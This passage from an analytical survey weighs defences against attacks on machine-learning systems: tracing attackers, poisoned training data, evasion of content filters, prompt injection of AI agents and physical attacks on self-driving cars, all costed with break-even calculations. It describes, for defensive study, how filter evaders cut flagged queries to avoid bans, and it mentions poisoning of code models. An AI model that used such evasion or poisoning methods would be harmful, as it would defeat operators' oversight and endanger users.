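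Choi, Ma and Alfeld (2026), in *SHERLOC*, try to infer the three usual parts of a threat model: the attacker's knowledge (K), capabilities (C) and goal (O). They assume that he picks the best change open to him:

α* = arg max g(f(x + α)), over every α that C allows

Here x is the original input, α is the change, f is the model as the attacker imagines it (his K), and g is his gain, which depends on O. The program then searches for the K, C and O whose predicted attacks are closest to those the defender has seen.

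For linear models, which multiply each input number by a weight and add up the results, Choi and colleagues prove that an attack has no unique explanation. For any attack and any guess about two of the three characteristics, some value of the third makes that attack the best choice. Suppose someone fools a credit-scoring model by changing one number on an application by three units and another by one. If the difficulty of a change grows with its square, an attacker would make these changes if he thought the first number counted three times as much as the second and found both equally easy to change. He would make the same changes if he thought both counted equally and found the second three times as hard to change.

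In experiments, the program reproduced the observed attacks almost perfectly but often recovered little about the attacker. On artificial data with linear models, its score for recovering the attacker's abilities fell from 1.00 to 0.07 as the model's input grew from two numbers to sixteen (1 is as good as knowing the truth, and 0 is no better than the starting guess). It did better with polynomial models, where attacks on different inputs give different information about the attacker. On artificial data with these models, it recovered the attacker's goals and abilities almost exactly, but its score for the attacker's knowledge stayed near 0.5 whether it was given 100 attacks or 5,000.

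A wrong profile of the attacker can still help the defender. Choi and colleagues trained models to resist the inferred attacker. This training provided 89% to 100% of the benefit of knowing the true attacker in most tests, and 72% to 105% when the program had to infer the attacker's goals. A control given the same background information but no attacks achieved only 15% to 20%.

In the classification tests, knowing the true attacker raised the probability that the model assigned to the right answer by only 2 to 6.5 percentage points. Choi and colleagues tested only simple models and assumed that the defender already knows the general mathematical form of the attacker, so the results may not carry over to the neural network in a car. Even a perfect profile would not identify the attacker, because two people with the same knowledge, abilities and goals have the same profile. The method is a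 way to harden a model but does not increase the attacker's risk of arrest.

### Marked copies of a model

A supplier with many customers can give each of them a slightly different copy of its model. *Sitatapatra* (2019) describes a defence that does this to stop an attack built on one copy from working on the others. As a side effect, the supplier could often tell from an altered image which copy the attacker had used, which cryptographers call traitor tracing.

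*Identification of the Adversary from a Single Adversarial Example* (Cheng, Min and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for tracing an attack to its source, in which each copy of the model ignores its own random set of pixels. *Identification of Collusive Adversaries from a Single Adversarial Example* (Hu, Cheng and Dou, 2024), a student project supervised by the earlier paper's first author, explains how the method works.

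1. The supplier trains one model and makes a copy for each customer. In each copy it blanks out a different random half of the pixels in every image, and retrains only the first few layers.
2. The attacker queries his copy until he finds a change that fools it. The blanked pixels have no effect on that copy's answers, so the attack tends to leave them nearly alone.
3. The investigator subtracts the original image from the altered one, which leaves the change, δ.
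4. For each copy, the investigator averages the size of the change over the pixels that this copy ignores. The copy with the lowest average is the suspect.

Suppose an image has four pixels, and the attack changed them by 0, 6, 5 and 1. Copy A ignores the first and fourth pixels, which changed by an average of 0.5. Copy B ignores the first and third, for an average of 2.5, and copy C ignores the second and fourth, for an average of 3.5. The evidence points to copy A because its average is the lowest.

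Hu and colleagues tested the method with ten copies, on photographs of everyday objects and of German road signs, against two black-box attacks. They picked the right copy 91% to 97% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. When two customers blended their altered images, the method identified both in 56% to 85% of cases on average, depending on the images, the network and the attack, compared with about 2% for guessing. The investigator had to know that there were two attackers and have the original image, though Cheng and colleagues also have a version that works without the original.

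Marking the copies also made the system harder to attack. In one test, an altered image built using one copy fooled only 17% to 18% of the others, whereas it would have fooled all of them if the copies had been identical. But marking also made customers' copies less accurate on ordinary images. One network's accuracy on road signs fell from 98.36% to 96.68%, which roughly doubled its error rate. The largest drop was ten percentage points, for another network classifying everyday objects.

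As an example of how suppliers might use the method, Hu and colleagues describe customers who use their own cars to design a sticker for a road sign. The researchers tested only digital images, though. A sticker would be harder to trace because the ignored pixels have fixed positions in the camera's picture, while a sign moves across it and grows as the car approaches.

A bigger problem is that some copy always has the lowest average, so the method as described points to a customer even if the attacker built the sticker on a substitute model at home. *ZK-Trace* (2026), which traces leaked copies of a model rather than altered inputs, reports tests of a rule that never identified an innocent holder. With ten marked copies, the rule identified all 160 single copies and 712 of 720 blends of two. The marks lowered each copy's accuracy by about 4.5 percentage points. A supplier with a million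 customers would compare each leaked copy against a million marks instead of ten, which creates far more chances for a false match.

Marking a million copies also takes a lot of computation if each needs its own training. *Hot-Swap MarkBoard* (2025) avoids this by swapping parts of the model in and out according to each user's signature. The paper argues for marking copies because legal accountability requires the owner to identify the specific user. A mark identifies only the customer who received the copy, and the culprit may be one of the customer's employees or someone who stole it. A carmaker is better placed than most owners because it can match a copy to a car and the car to its registered keeper, whom the police can question.

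### Poisoned training data

In a poisoning attack, an attacker slips altered examples into a company's training data so that the model later errs on inputs the attacker chooses. In *Poison Forensics*, Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2021) trace one such error back to the examples that caused it.

Estimating how much each training example contributed to the error works badly, because poisoned examples cause the error together and each has little effect alone. An established method of this type found fewer than 69% of the poisoned examples in a small image dataset, and on a large one it had not finished after 15 days. Shan and colleagues instead rule out harmless examples in batches.

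1. Calculate how each training example influences the last layer of the model.
2. Split the examples into two groups with similar influence.
3. Make the model unlearn one group, then show it the attacker's input again.
4. If the attack works at least as well as before, clear that group.
5. Repeat with the remaining examples until nothing more can be cleared.

The fourth step compares two losses. Let L be the distance between the model's answer and the one the attacker wants. The investigator clears a group if

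L after unlearning ≤ L before unlearning

If L starts at 0.10 and drops to 0.08 once the model unlearns the first group, that group did not contribute to the attack. If unlearning the second group raises L to 2.5, that group contains the poisoned data.

Shan and colleagues tested their tracing method on nine combinations of attack and data, covering photographs, faces and malware, with 1,000 errors for each. At least 98.4% of the examples they flagged were poisoned, and they found at least 96.8% of the poisoned examples. Attackers who knew about the method and tried to defeat it lowered these figures by less than 4%. A trace took between two minutes and three and a half hours.

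The investigator needs the complete training data, the model and the exact input that caused the error, and at least half of the data must be clean. A company can't run the trace if it has deleted its training data or never notices the error.

Even a very accurate method produces some false suspects. In one test, the attacker poisoned 5,000 of 50,000 images. At the accuracy reported for that test, the method finds 4,945 of them and wrongly flags about 25 clean ones. If the images came from members of the public, an investigator who accused the contributor of every flagged image would accuse up to 25 innocent people. Counting flagged images by contributor would help a great deal, because a poisoner has to supply many poisoned images and an innocent person will rarely have more than one image flagged.

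That count requires records of where each image came from. With them, the company can find the supplier, or find the point at which somebody broke into the supplier's systems and inserted the images, in which case the supplier is also a victim.

Shan and colleagues argue that tracing favours the defender over time, because one successful trace is enough to hold an attacker accountable, while a defence has to work every time. This depends on the trace leading to a person. If it leads only to a throwaway account, the attacker can start again with a new one.

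Later work extends the idea to other kinds of training, such as federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model and send a server their updates but not their data. In *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2025) had the server keep some of these updates so that it could later identify the devices that had sent harmful ones. They also found that Shan and colleagues' method works less well when the training data is unbalanced, as real data often is.

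*Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026) presents a method for tracing dangerous suggestions by a code-writing model to the training files that caused them. It reports that the method rarely missed such a file, even when the attacker knew exactly how it worked. The rate of false alarms matters more to the programmers who wrote the other files, because a false alarm could implicate them in the attack.

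*TracLLM* (2025) traces a language model's wrong answer to text the model read while working. It looks for the passages that led to the answer, including any that an attacker planted. This would help a company find the web page or email behind a prompt injection, but not necessarily the person who wrote it. In the Cline case, the writer is still unknown.

### Flagged queries and the price of a new account

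When the attacker queries the target directly, the trail starts in the operator's logs. Researchers usually measure the cost of such an attack by its total number of queries. For a security filter, Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argue that this is the wrong measure. A social network doesn't mind if someone uploads a thousand holiday photographs, but every picture that its filter flags as pornographic brings the account closer to a ban. They write the attacker's cost as

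cost = (total queries × c₀) + (flagged queries × c₁)

where c₀ is the small cost of any query and c₁ the much larger extra cost of a flagged one. From the published rules of Facebook and Twitter, they estimate that c₁ is 1,000 to 10,000 times c₀.

Existing attacks treated flagged and unflagged queries alike. In a test on an image classifier, a filter would have flagged at least half of their queries. Debenedetti and colleagues showed that an attacker can cut the number of flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3, usually by sending more queries in total. Under rules like Meta's, which block an account from posting for a day after seven violations, they estimated that an attacker on a commercial filter would need about 12 accounts instead of 25.

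Suppose, for example, that each flagged query carries a 5% chance of a ban and a new account costs $10, so c₁ is 5% of $10, or $0.50. Every query, flagged or not, costs a tenth of a cent.

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Total queries | 400 | 2,000 |
| Flagged queries | 300 | 100 |
| Expected bans | 15 | 5 |
| Cost if a new account costs $10 | $150.40 | $52 |
| Cost if a new account costs $400 | $6,000.40 | $2,002 |

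Attack B sends five times as many queries as attack A but costs about a third as much. Limiting only the total number of queries would push attackers towards A, which is easier to notice, but would barely raise the cost of either attack. Raising the price of an account to $400 makes both attacks unprofitable for someone who stands to gain $1,500, even if nobody identifies her.

Bans also create chances to identify her. If each replacement account carries an independent 2% risk that she gives herself away, for instance by paying with her own card, the total risk is 26% for the 15 replacements in attack A and about 10% for the five in attack B. The operator benefits from this only if it connects the accounts. Otherwise they look like unrelated users who each broke the rules a few times. Shared payment details, similar timing and near-identical inputs can all connect accounts, though attackers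 who know what the operator looks for can weaken these signals.

Defenders can't identify every attacker from logs of flagged queries. A transfer attack needs no flagged queries to the target, although it succeeds less often. A company that sells a content filter to other businesses can't treat a flagged picture as suspicious, because its customers are supposed to send it bad pictures. This was the case for the commercial filter that Debenedetti and colleagues attacked.

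### Identity checks and signed records

Operators can make attribution easier by collecting evidence of users' identities before an attack. In April 2025, OpenAI began asking organisations for a government-issued identity document before they could use some of its most advanced models through its API. Each document could verify only one organisation every 90 days, so a banned user who wanted to return sooner needed somebody else's document. In February 2026, the company introduced Trusted Access for Cyber, which lets security professionals verify their identity to do work that OpenAI's safeguards might otherwise block.

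Requiring an identity document from people who want a sensitive capability raises both the attacker's costs and her risk of punishment, as a credit card check does. Most users don't want such a capability, so they don't have to show one. Like bans, these identity checks don't help against attacks on open-weight models or indirect prompt injection.

For data, the equivalent is a digital signature. A contributor signs a file with a secret key, and anyone can use the matching public key to check who signed it and that nobody has changed it since. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* criticises an earlier survey of poisoning attacks for overlooking this old technique. If a company accepts only signed training files and checks each contributor's identity when registering their key, a trace like that of Shan and colleagues can identify the contributor by name.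 Operators can also sign their own logs so that they can later show a court that nobody has edited them.

A signature proves that the signer had the key, which makes it harder to deny signing the file later. But the signer may have stolen the key. A signature also doesn't show that the file is harmless, since an attacker can sign a file he has poisoned.

A service can embed an invisible watermark in a picture to identify the user who made it. *Training robust watermarking model may hurt authentication!* (2026) describes how an attacker can copy such a watermark from a single picture, perhaps one found online, and put it on pictures that user never made. Designers want watermarks to survive cropping and compression, but a watermark that robust may also survive a move to another picture. Anyone can strip off a digital signature, but because it can't be moved to a different file, it is better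 evidence than a watermark for deciding whom to punish.

### What tracing costs people who have done nothing

Identity checks burden everyone who passes through them. The operator holds identity documents linked to what people asked an AI system, and these records are valuable to thieves and governments. People without an accepted document lose access, as do people in countries the operator doesn't support. A dissident or a journalist's source may have an accepted document but good reason not to show it.

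When an attacker uses a stolen identity, identity checks implicate its owner. The gang behind the Chinese tax fraud, for example, left records that described other people. The stricter a check is supposed to be, the more the police will trust its result, and the harder it will be for the victim to prove that she was somewhere else.

Automatic penalties also catch ordinary users, because a filter can wrongly flag a harmless picture, such as one of a puppy. According to Debenedetti and colleagues, Facebook's rules block an account from posting for 30 days after ten violations. Facebook also lets people upload albums of 1,000 photographs. If the filter wrongly flagged 1% of harmless pictures and nobody reviewed the results, one full album would be enough for a 30-day block.

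The rarer attacks are, the larger the share of accusations that are false. Suppose 100 of an operator's million users are attackers, and a tracing method catches 95% of them while wrongly accusing only 0.1% of everyone else. It accuses 95 attackers and about 1,000 innocent people, so only 9% of the accused are guilty. These errors barely weaken deterrence, because an attacker has a 95% risk of being accused and an honest user only 0.1%, but they harm the thousand innocent people. An operator could reasonably ask all the accused users to verify their identity, or suspend them until an employee has looked at their logs. A prosecutor would need evidence of another kind, such as a payment or a seized computer, before charging any of them.

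## Ranking threats by likelihood, harm and cost of defence

A company that can trace attackers through a payment or a number plate can leave more of its defence to the police. The usual methods for ranking threats don't account for this. They mostly measure how difficult an attack is, and a few also measure how conspicuous it is.

### Scores for attacks on autonomous vehicles

*Risk Assessment for Security Threats and Vulnerabilities of Autonomous Vehicles* (Chakraborty and Chen, 2024), a University of California report, tries to rank attacks by how likely anyone is to use them. It covers 56 papers, published from 2017 to 2023, on physical attacks against the part of a self-driving car that detects the road and the objects on it. It starts from the premise that an attack that works well in tests can still be a poor choice for a real attacker. One successful laser attack, for example, needs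 about $10,000 of equipment that is hard to carry and visible to everyone on the street.

They list seven factors that affect an attacker's choice: knowledge of the system, success rate, reliability in different weather and light, ease of deployment, stealth, cost, and whether researchers tested the attack on a whole vehicle or only on a component. So far they have scored three. Each attack gets 1, 2/3 or 1/3 on each factor, where 1 is best for the attacker, and the overall score is

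score = ease of deployment × stealth × cheapness

| Attack | Ease of deployment | Stealth | Cheapness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed image of a person or car | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Patch stuck on an object | 1 | 2/3 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Camouflage sticker covering a whole object | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 0.44 |
| Specially shaped object | 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 0.33 |
| Electromagnetic interference | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0.07 |
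| Projected light | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.04 |
| Laser or infrared light | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.04 |
| Sound aimed at the camera's stabiliser | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.04 |

Printed images rank first because anyone with a printer can make one and it can pass for a roadside advert. Chakraborty and Chen recommend that engineers and policymakers concentrate on the top three threats.

The scores estimate likelihood from features of the attacks, without counting real attackers. Chakraborty and Chen call the values subjective and say that better ones would require a user study. They write the score as a probability, but it works only as a ranking. If it were a probability, a score of 1 would mean that somebody is certain to use the attack, and scoring the other four factors could only lower the results.

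Past attacks on robotaxis offer a rough test of these scores. Putting a traffic cone on the bonnet is as easy and cheap as an attack can be, but anyone can see it, so it would score 1 × 1/3 × 1, or 0.33, half the score of a patch. Yet people have repeatedly stopped robotaxis with cones, and nobody has confirmed a malicious patch on a public road. The patch's score is too high partly because it leaves out the success rate, and most of the sticker attacks failed in the car park tests. The cone also scores lower for being visible, but stealth is worth nothing to attackers like Safe Street Rebel, who wanted publicity.

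Adding a fourth factor, the attacker's chance of staying anonymous, could change the order again. A printed image in rented advertising space might get 1/3, because somebody paid for the space. Camouflage on a car with a number plate might also get 1/3, and a patch 2/3. These values are judgements too. With them, the patch ranks first at 0.44, while the printed image drops to 0.33 and the camouflage to 0.15.

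### The car industry's standard

Carmakers rate attacks under ISO/SAE 21434, the international standard for vehicle cybersecurity. An analyst rates how feasible each route of attack is, from very low to high, then combines that rating with the possible harm to get a risk value from 1 to 5. The standard doesn't prescribe how to rate feasibility, but it gives three example methods, which *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026) compares.

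The simplest example rates attacks only by the attacker's position. The rating is high for an attack over a network, medium for one from an adjacent network, low for one that needs local access, and very low for one that needs physical access.

Another borrows part of CVSS, a common scale for software flaws:

E = 8.22 × V × C × P × U

V depends on the attacker's position, C on the complexity of the attack, P on the privileges the attacker needs, and U on whether a user must take some action. For physical access V is 0.20, so E is at most 0.91, even when the other three values are those of the easiest attack. Any value up to 1.05 counts as very low. Extracting the key to a whole fleet through an unlocked test port therefore gets the same rating as extracting a key from a well-protected chip.

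The remaining example adds up points for five factors.

| Factor | Points, from easiest to hardest |
|---|---|
| Time | up to a day 0, a week 1, a month 4, six months 17, longer 19 |
| Expertise | layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, several experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 |
| Window of opportunity | unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
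| Equipment | standard 0, specialised 4, custom-made 7, several custom-made items 9 |

A total of up to 13 points means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low.

None of the three includes the risk of punishment. The window of opportunity comes closest. The points system derives from ISO/IEC 18045, a method for evaluating security products. *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025), guidance from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, adapts the same method. In that guidance, an unlimited window means that the attacker runs no risk of detection during access. An analyst can therefore account for the chance that somebody interrupts the attack, but not for the chance that the attacker is arrested later.

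This scoring leaves out the attacker's risk of punishment. Suppose the man at the junction and the woman at her keyboard each need a month, expert skill, public information and standard equipment, which makes 10 points. His window of opportunity is easy, which adds one point, and hers is unlimited, which adds none. Both attacks count as highly feasible, although in the earlier example his risk of punishment was 300 times hers.

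Rating attacks by position seems to handle the pair better. Her attack gets a high rating, and his gets a very low one if the analyst treats a roadside sticker as physical access. But physical access doesn't always expose an attacker. Breier and Hou point out that a car's owner can work on it without a time limit, perhaps to defeat a speed limiter or alter the odometer. Someone else can buy a spare part of the same type and study it in a laboratory. Neither has to worry about passers-by, and if every car of that type uses the same key, the person in the laboratory may learn how to attack all of them.

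Even the points system can give the same attack very different ratings. Breier and Hou rated an attack that uses an electromagnetic pulse to disrupt a check on the car's software. The attack received all four ratings, depending on who was attacking and whether somebody had already published the method. Publication matters so much partly because the points for time jump from 4 to 17 once the work takes more than a month.

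When several routes lead to the same harm, the standard suggests using the easiest route's rating. Breier and Hou turn this into a rule for when a simple route makes a sophisticated one irrelevant. Gilmer and colleagues argued similarly that an attacker would knock a stop sign over rather than put a sticker on it. The rule can mislead when the simple route carries a higher risk of arrest. In the earlier example, that risk made removing the sign unprofitable, but the sticker was still worth using.

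Some methods outside the car industry's standard describe the attacker more fully. *Towards Principled Analysis and Mitigation of Space Cyber Risks* (2025) describes one for space systems that rates motivation, difficulty and capability, with seven levels of capability from "script kiddies" to the most capable states. It assumes that more important systems attract more motivated attackers, but an important system may also have an owner who will retaliate. *Autonomous Vehicle Security* (2024) applies DREAD, a scoring scheme that counts the users an attack affects.

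The best precedent for including punishment in a threat model is Casey (2007), *Threat Agent Library Helps Identify Information Security Risks*, which describes 22 types of attacker that the chip company Intel used in its own planning. Two of the eight attributes used to describe them bear on deterrence: how far the attacker will break the law, and whether he tries to hide his identity. Intel's *Understanding Cyberthreat Motivations to Improve Defense* (2015) added motivation, because it affects how to plan a defence. Casey also warns of a "TV news effect", in which too much of the budget goes to defending against the most publicised attackers, and attacks that put stickers on stop signs may well be an example.

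### Break-even analysis of airline security

A company can't tell from a rating of "high" or 0.67 whether a defence is worth its price. For that it needs the expected number of attacks, which is usually the figure it knows least about. Stewart and Mueller (2013), in *Terrorism Risks and Cost-Benefit Analysis of Aviation Security*, instead calculate how many attacks would justify a measure. Readers can then judge whether the true number is likely to be higher.

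They studied ways to stop hijackers from repeating the attacks of 11 September 2001. A measure's yearly net benefit is

(attacks per year × loss per attack × reduction in risk) − cost per year

Setting this to zero gives the break-even point:

attacks per year = cost per year / (loss per attack × reduction in risk)

How much a defence reduces risk depends on what the other defences let through. Stewart and Mueller assume that passenger screening, crews, passengers and hardened cockpit doors together stop about 93% of attempts. Out of 1,000 attempts, roughly 66 would succeed. A second barrier, which protects the cockpit while its door is open, would stop three quarters of those 66, or about 50, reducing the risk by 5 percentage points. The table assumes a loss of $50 billion per successful attack.

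| Measure | Cost per year | Reduction in risk | Break-even point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second cockpit barrier | $13.5 million | 5 points | 0.5% a year, or one attack in 200 years |
| Armed pilots | $22 million | 2 points | 2% a year, or one attack in 50 years |
| Air marshals | $1.2 billion | 1 point | 2.4 attacks a year |

The attacks in the last column are those that would succeed if there were no security. Stewart and Mueller round up the reduction for marshals. Their assumptions give about 0.66 points, which raises the break-even rate to 3.6 attacks a year.

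Nobody knows the rate of such attacks, but two or three a year is far above anything on record, so the marshals fail the test. The barrier passes it for anyone who expects more than one attempt every 200 years. Even if a successful attack cost only $10 billion and the barrier reduced the risk by only 3 points, one attempt about every 22 years would justify it. People whose estimates of the attack rate differ by a factor of ten could therefore agree on both measures. Armed pilots are harder to judge, because under the least favourable assumptions it would take an attack about every five years to justify them.

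The method has weak points, most of which Stewart and Mueller acknowledge. The effectiveness figures are largely judgements, the defences may not work independently, and terrorists may change their methods. The study also assumes that marshals are on 10% of flights, but they might deter more hijackers than that figure suggests if hijackers believe marshals are on most flights. Even if they were as effective as marshals on 25% of flights would be, there would still have to be about 1.4 attacks a year to justify their cost.

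Stewart and Mueller take some comfort from research showing that many terrorists are unskilled and plan badly. That research was more reassuring in 2013 than it is now, because a beginner has already broken into 14 companies with the help of AI.

A robotaxi operator could use the same calculation. Suppose a more robust sign-recognition model costs an extra $2 million a year and would prevent half of the crashes that stickers cause, at $10 million each. It breaks even at

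2 / (10 × 0.5) = 0.4 crashes a year

Waymo's record can't show whether the true figure is higher. With no confirmed case so far, the 95% upper limit is about 2.3 such crashes a year at the current 208 million miles a year. Even that limit assumes investigators would recognise the cause of every crash. Lowering it to 0.4 would take a total of nearly 1.6 billion miles without a case, which Waymo's cars would reach in about six more years at the present rate.

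The operator can learn more by working out how many encounters with a sticker would cause 0.4 crashes a year, the break-even point. If a sticker fools 6.67% of passing cars, and 3% of those cars (an invented figure) have a serious crash, one encounter in 500 ends in a crash, so breaking even takes 200 encounters a year. That many robotaxis might pass a single sticker on a busy route within weeks, but it would probably fool about 13 of them, and engineers who compare errors across the fleet should notice the problem after the first few. That comparison is likely to cost much less than $2 million.

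### A longer threat model

The usual threat model covers the attacker's goal, knowledge and capabilities. Seven more questions would supply most of what a break-even calculation needs.

1. What type of person would do this: an opportunist, a criminal, an ideologue, a state agent or an insider?
2. Does someone have to be near the target, and for how long?
3. How likely is anyone to identify the attacker, to the standard that the planned response requires?
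4. Would the threat of punishment change this attacker's mind?
5. How many victims can one attack reach?
6. Can the victims undo the harm?
7. What does the fix cost, including lost accuracy and convenience, and which accidents would it also prevent?

The first four answers help to estimate the number of attacks, and the next two the harm that each one does. The fix then pays if

(attacks per year × harm per attack × share of harm prevented) + savings on accidents > cost per year

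The accident savings are the difference from the airline formula. The break-even formula for robust models makes the same comparison per prediction instead of per year.

Anyone who already has a good count of attacks should use it without adjusting for deterrence. People who were deterred didn't attack, so they are already missing from the count, and lowering it further would count deterrence twice. The questions about identification and punishment matter when there is no count or when conditions are about to change. For example, a robotaxi company expanding to a city where prosecutors don't treat egging as a crime shouldn't assume that its old attack rate will hold.

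### Six cases

The entries in the next two tables are judgements. Those on robotaxis, filters and AI agents draw on the incidents and tests described earlier, while those on satellite navigation and military systems rest on general reasoning.

| Case | Likely attacker | Physical presence | Chance of identification | Response to punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sticker on a road sign | Opportunist with technical skill | Yes, briefly | Medium | Strong |
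| Obstruction of a robotaxi | Opportunist or protester | Yes | Medium | Mixed |
| Spoofing of sensors or satellite navigation | Criminal, prankster or state | Within range | Medium for sensors, lower for satellite signals | Mixed |
| Evasion of a spam or malware filter | Criminal | No | Very low | Weak at the present risk |
| Prompt injection of an AI agent | Criminal or prankster | No | Very low | Weak at the present risk |
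| State attack on a military vision system | Soldiers or intelligence officers | Sometimes | High for the state, low for the person | Little to prosecution, some to retaliation |

Criminals who evade filters may fear prison as much as anyone else, but the threat deters them only weakly because they have little reason to expect it. Someone who puts an adversarial sticker on a road sign probably has qualifications and a career to lose, as did the researchers who chose not to alter real signs.

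In the second table, priority means how much engineering aimed specifically at attackers seems justified, with 1 as the highest.

| Case | Victims per attack | Can they undo the harm? | Fix and its cost | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection of an AI agent | Up to thousands | Partly | Limits on what the agent may do alone: medium | 1 |
| State attack on a military vision system | One target, or every system that shares the model | Often not | Worst-case testing, other sensors, human checks: high | 2 |
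| Evasion of a spam or malware filter | Up to thousands | Partly | Several filters, frequent updates: medium | 3 |
| Spoofing of sensors or satellite navigation | One vehicle, or all in range | Not after a serious crash | Cross-checks between sensors: medium | 4 |
| Sticker on a road sign | One car at a time | Not after a serious crash | Map check: low. Robust model: high | 5 |
| Obstruction of a robotaxi | One car | Usually | Remote staff, stored footage: low | 6 |

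Prompt injection ranks first because the law does little to prevent it and a single message can reach thousands of machines, as in the Cline case. Attacks on military vision systems rank second to it because an enemy can often hide a vehicle with netting or a decoy without studying the model. An army still has to expect these attacks in wartime and can't prosecute the enemy's soldiers, so it makes sense to test these systems against the worst case, as laboratories usually do. Attacks on filters are far more common but rank lower because most messages that get through do little harm.

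Obstruction is the most common attack on robotaxis, but it ranks last because a more robust model wouldn't prevent it. Police, prosecutors and the operator's own staff can do more to stop it.

An AI company may have to choose between filters and agents, and a carmaker between stickers and spoofing. Research funders may have to compare stickers with prompt injection, but no single organisation has to choose among all six. The figures below are invented, apart from the two success rates. The 0.2% for stickers is the one encounter in 500 from the robotaxi example. For prompt injection, models obeyed hidden instructions about 1% of the time when a page kept its structure, and the table assumes that one in ten of those cases does serious harm.

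| | Stickers on signs | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Cars or agents attacked per year | 5 | 10,000 |
| Chance of serious harm each time | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Cost of the harm | $10 million | $100,000 |
| Expected loss per year | $100,000 | $1 million |

A tenfold change in any one of these figures would make the losses equal, and a larger change would reverse the ranking. The evidence doesn't establish the figures to within a factor of ten. For example, the upper limit on sticker attacks from Waymo's record alone varied a hundredfold.

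Several other assumptions could reverse the ranking:

- If an attacker can show false signs on hacked digital billboards, nobody has to visit the street and one break-in can reach every passing car. Attacks on sign recognition would then belong near the top.
- A sticker may fool a fleet of identical cars every time or not at all, as in the car park tests. An attacker who finds one that works on a large fleet has far better odds than 6.67%.
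- Cheaper equipment would move spoofing up. If a pocket device replaced the $10,000 laser rig, its score on Chakraborty and Chen's scale could rise as much as 27-fold.
- If criminals start to stop robotaxis in order to rob or hurt the passengers, the harm is no longer easy to undo, and a way to drive off safely becomes more valuable.
- A company could push prompt injection down the list by making its agent ask before it sends money, deletes files or publishes anything.
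- If a person checks every target before a weapon fires, a fooled military model may cost only a few minutes. The check helps less if that person has learned to trust the model.

### The case for worrying about catastrophes first

One objection is that rare catastrophes should dominate any such ranking. An attack that has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening each year and would do $100 billion of damage has an expected cost of $100 million a year, a thousand times the figure for stickers. The people most likely to attempt it may not care about prison. The hijacking studies cover too few terrorists to show whether tougher measures deterred them.

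The objection holds for some attacks. Someone who wants to kill many people will choose a method that reaches many people, such as a malicious software update or a false entry in a map that every car in a fleet uses. An attacker could do either from abroad. A company that operates thousands of identical vehicles should treat both as more serious than anything in the robotaxi record. An enemy attack that exploits a weakness in a model used across an army's drones belongs in the same group.

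An attacker's indifference to punishment doesn't make a sticker attack much more likely, because it removes the legal deterrent to every other method too, including the simple ones. A sticker endangers the people around one car, and someone willing to die or spend life in prison could kill more people by driving a lorry into a crowd.

A huge loss also doesn't justify every defence, because the result depends on what the defence costs and how much it prevents. Even if an attack caused $200 billion in losses and air marshals were twice as effective as assumed, there would have to be an attack about every three years for them to break even. The one-in-a-thousand chance is also a guess. If the true chance is one in 100,000, the expected cost falls from $100 million to $1 million, and records of attacks on AI systems are too short to distinguish between the two probabilities.

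Stewart and Mueller argue that governments can reasonably work with averages like these because they can absorb large losses. A company that one disaster would bankrupt has reason to be more cautious, at least if its owners want it to survive. Limited liability weakens the owners' incentive to be cautious, because they can lose only what they invested.

### Safeguards that also prevent accidents

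Engineers can avoid much of this guesswork by choosing defences that would be worth having even if there were no attackers. A car that keeps a map of stop signs can stop at a junction even if someone has covered the sign with a sticker, stolen it or parked a lorry in front of it. Radar and lidar, which measures distance with a laser, can detect an obstacle when sunlight, mud or an attacker's light blinds the camera. A car that slows down and stops safely when its sensors disagree has some protection against problems that nobody predicted.

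Suppose missing and hidden signs cause crashes that cost a fleet $3 million a year, and a map check would prevent 80% of them for $2 million. The check would save $2.4 million a year, which is more than it costs, even if nobody ever attacks. The operator doesn't have to estimate how many attackers there are, whether they fear prison or how likely a catastrophe is.

Backups and a confirmation before large payments similarly protect an AI agent's user from both hidden instructions and the agent's misunderstanding of honest requests. They are less useful against an instruction to copy private data, because leaked data can't be made secret again.

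Safety measures still protect less well against attackers than against accidents. If two sensors each independently miss an object once in 10,000 times, both will miss it once in 100 million. But an attacker can look for something that defeats both at once. Chakraborty and Chen describe specially shaped objects that deceive cameras and lidar together. According to Breier and Hou, researchers have shown that deliberate faults can also defeat paired processors that check each other's work, even ones certified to the car industry's highest safety level.

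Some safeguards also create new targets. A shared map helps against a sticker at one junction, but an attacker who can change the map can affect the whole fleet. People with traffic cones exploit safe stopping. A stop that prevents a crash usually causes a delay instead of an injury, which is worthwhile, though less so for a passenger whose car won't move while someone smashes the windscreen. A remote employee who can tell the car to leave would help.

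The order in which an operator buys defences also matters, as it does for airlines, because each layer leaves less for the next one to prevent. If the map check also stops 80% of the crashes that stickers would cause, the $2 million robust model can prevent only half of the remaining 20%. The model would then need 2 attacks a year to break even, up from 0.4, counting only attacks that would cause a crash in a car without the map check.
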